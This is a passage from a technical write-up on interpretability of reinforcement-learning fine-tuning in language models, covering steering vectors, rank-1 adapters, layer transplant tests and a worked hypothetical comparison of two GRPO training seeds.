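The vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. It mostly raised the probability that the answer would start with "To". Adding "To" to the unmodified model's prompt improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

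The vector one layer earlier instead acted on the output directly and through the final MLP, leaving the attention pattern unchanged. A vector inserted after the attention block did equally well, which confirms that the improvement didn't need attention.

Vectors at most other layers also recovered much of the gain. In the Qwen model, vectors trained at any layer before the last pushed the final residual stream in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75. Two runs could therefore act at different layers and have much the same effect on the output. At layers 14 and 15, however, vectors forced to be orthogonal to the original performed worse.

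*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) also traces much of RL's effect to how an answer begins. When the base version of Olmo-3-7B continued openings written by its RL-trained version, it solved 77.7% of problems, compared with 75.1% for the RL model alone. When the RL model continued the base model's openings, it solved only 43.7%, close to the base model's 41.7%. A layer that passes a transplant test may therefore determine how the answer begins, while the reasoning that follows relies on weights RL barely changed.

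*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) offers further evidence for this. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a thinking stage. Enlarging an RL delta trained for the non-thinking mode raised accuracy on AIME problems to a maximum of 72%, just below the 74% that the original model reached by thinking.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter for every large matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Together, the adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Each matrix's adapter responds to a single input direction, so one number per token shows how active it is. Some adapters became active on recognizable features such as the word "Wait".

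Removing the MLP adapters did much more damage than removing the attention adapters. Attempts to steer the model with individual directions were inconclusive, so a readable label for a direction doesn't establish what that direction does. The training was supervised, on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. To study RL this way, one could train the same adapters with RL or start from the leading directions of full RL deltas. Cai and colleagues found that those leading directions recover most of the reasoning gain.

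A comparison across RL seeds is still missing. Sinii and colleagues repeated training on a second dataset and again found "To" and "Step", but they don't report separate training seeds. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which traced GRPO's effects inside small models playing tic-tac-toe, varied the data and the initialization but not the training seed. Training steering vectors takes little enough compute to repeat with ten seeds. Comparing the vectors' directions and the tokens they make more likely would show whether RL produces the same mechanism each time.

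### Reading one hypothetical result

Suppose two GRPO runs, A and B, differ only in seed. Their mask correlation is 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a baseline matched on weight size, row and column. The cosine similarity between their weight deltas is 0.01. On 1,000 held-out problems, the models score as follows.

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 40% |
| Run A | 60% |
| Run A with layer 20 restored to the base model | 52% |
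| Run A with layer 20 from run B | 59% |
| Run A with run B's layer-20 changes, signs randomized | 51% |

The overlap shows that some weights are more likely to change than their size and position in the matrix predict. The optimizer or gradients unrelated to the reward could still cause the overlap, so the test needs the shuffled-reward control.

The cosine rules out using one run's delta to remove the other's. The two deltas could still share a small part that matters, and the cosine provides little information about layer 20 because that layer contributes only a fraction of the total.

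The transplant is the most informative result. Layer 20 matters in run A, and run B's version can replace it. The randomized version failed, so the replacement depends on the signs of run B's changes. We can't say that layer 20 holds 8 of the 20 points gained, because layers interact and the points lost for each layer separately need not add up to 20. We also can't say that RL needs to change this layer without testing a run in which layer 20 is frozen.

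The transplant moved every change in the layer, so we also cannot credit its success to the shared weights. A researcher can test their role by transplanting run B's changes at the shared positions alone, then an equally large change at the other positions, and comparing the scores.

The researcher can investigate how nearly orthogonal deltas can be interchangeable by recording the inputs x that each matrix in layer 20 receives on the test problems, then comparing ΔW_A x with ΔW_B x. If these outputs are similar, the runs made nearly the same change for inputs that occur in the task and differed mainly on inputs the task rarely produces. If the outputs differ, the runs improved the model in different ways, and later layers turned both changes into correct answers.
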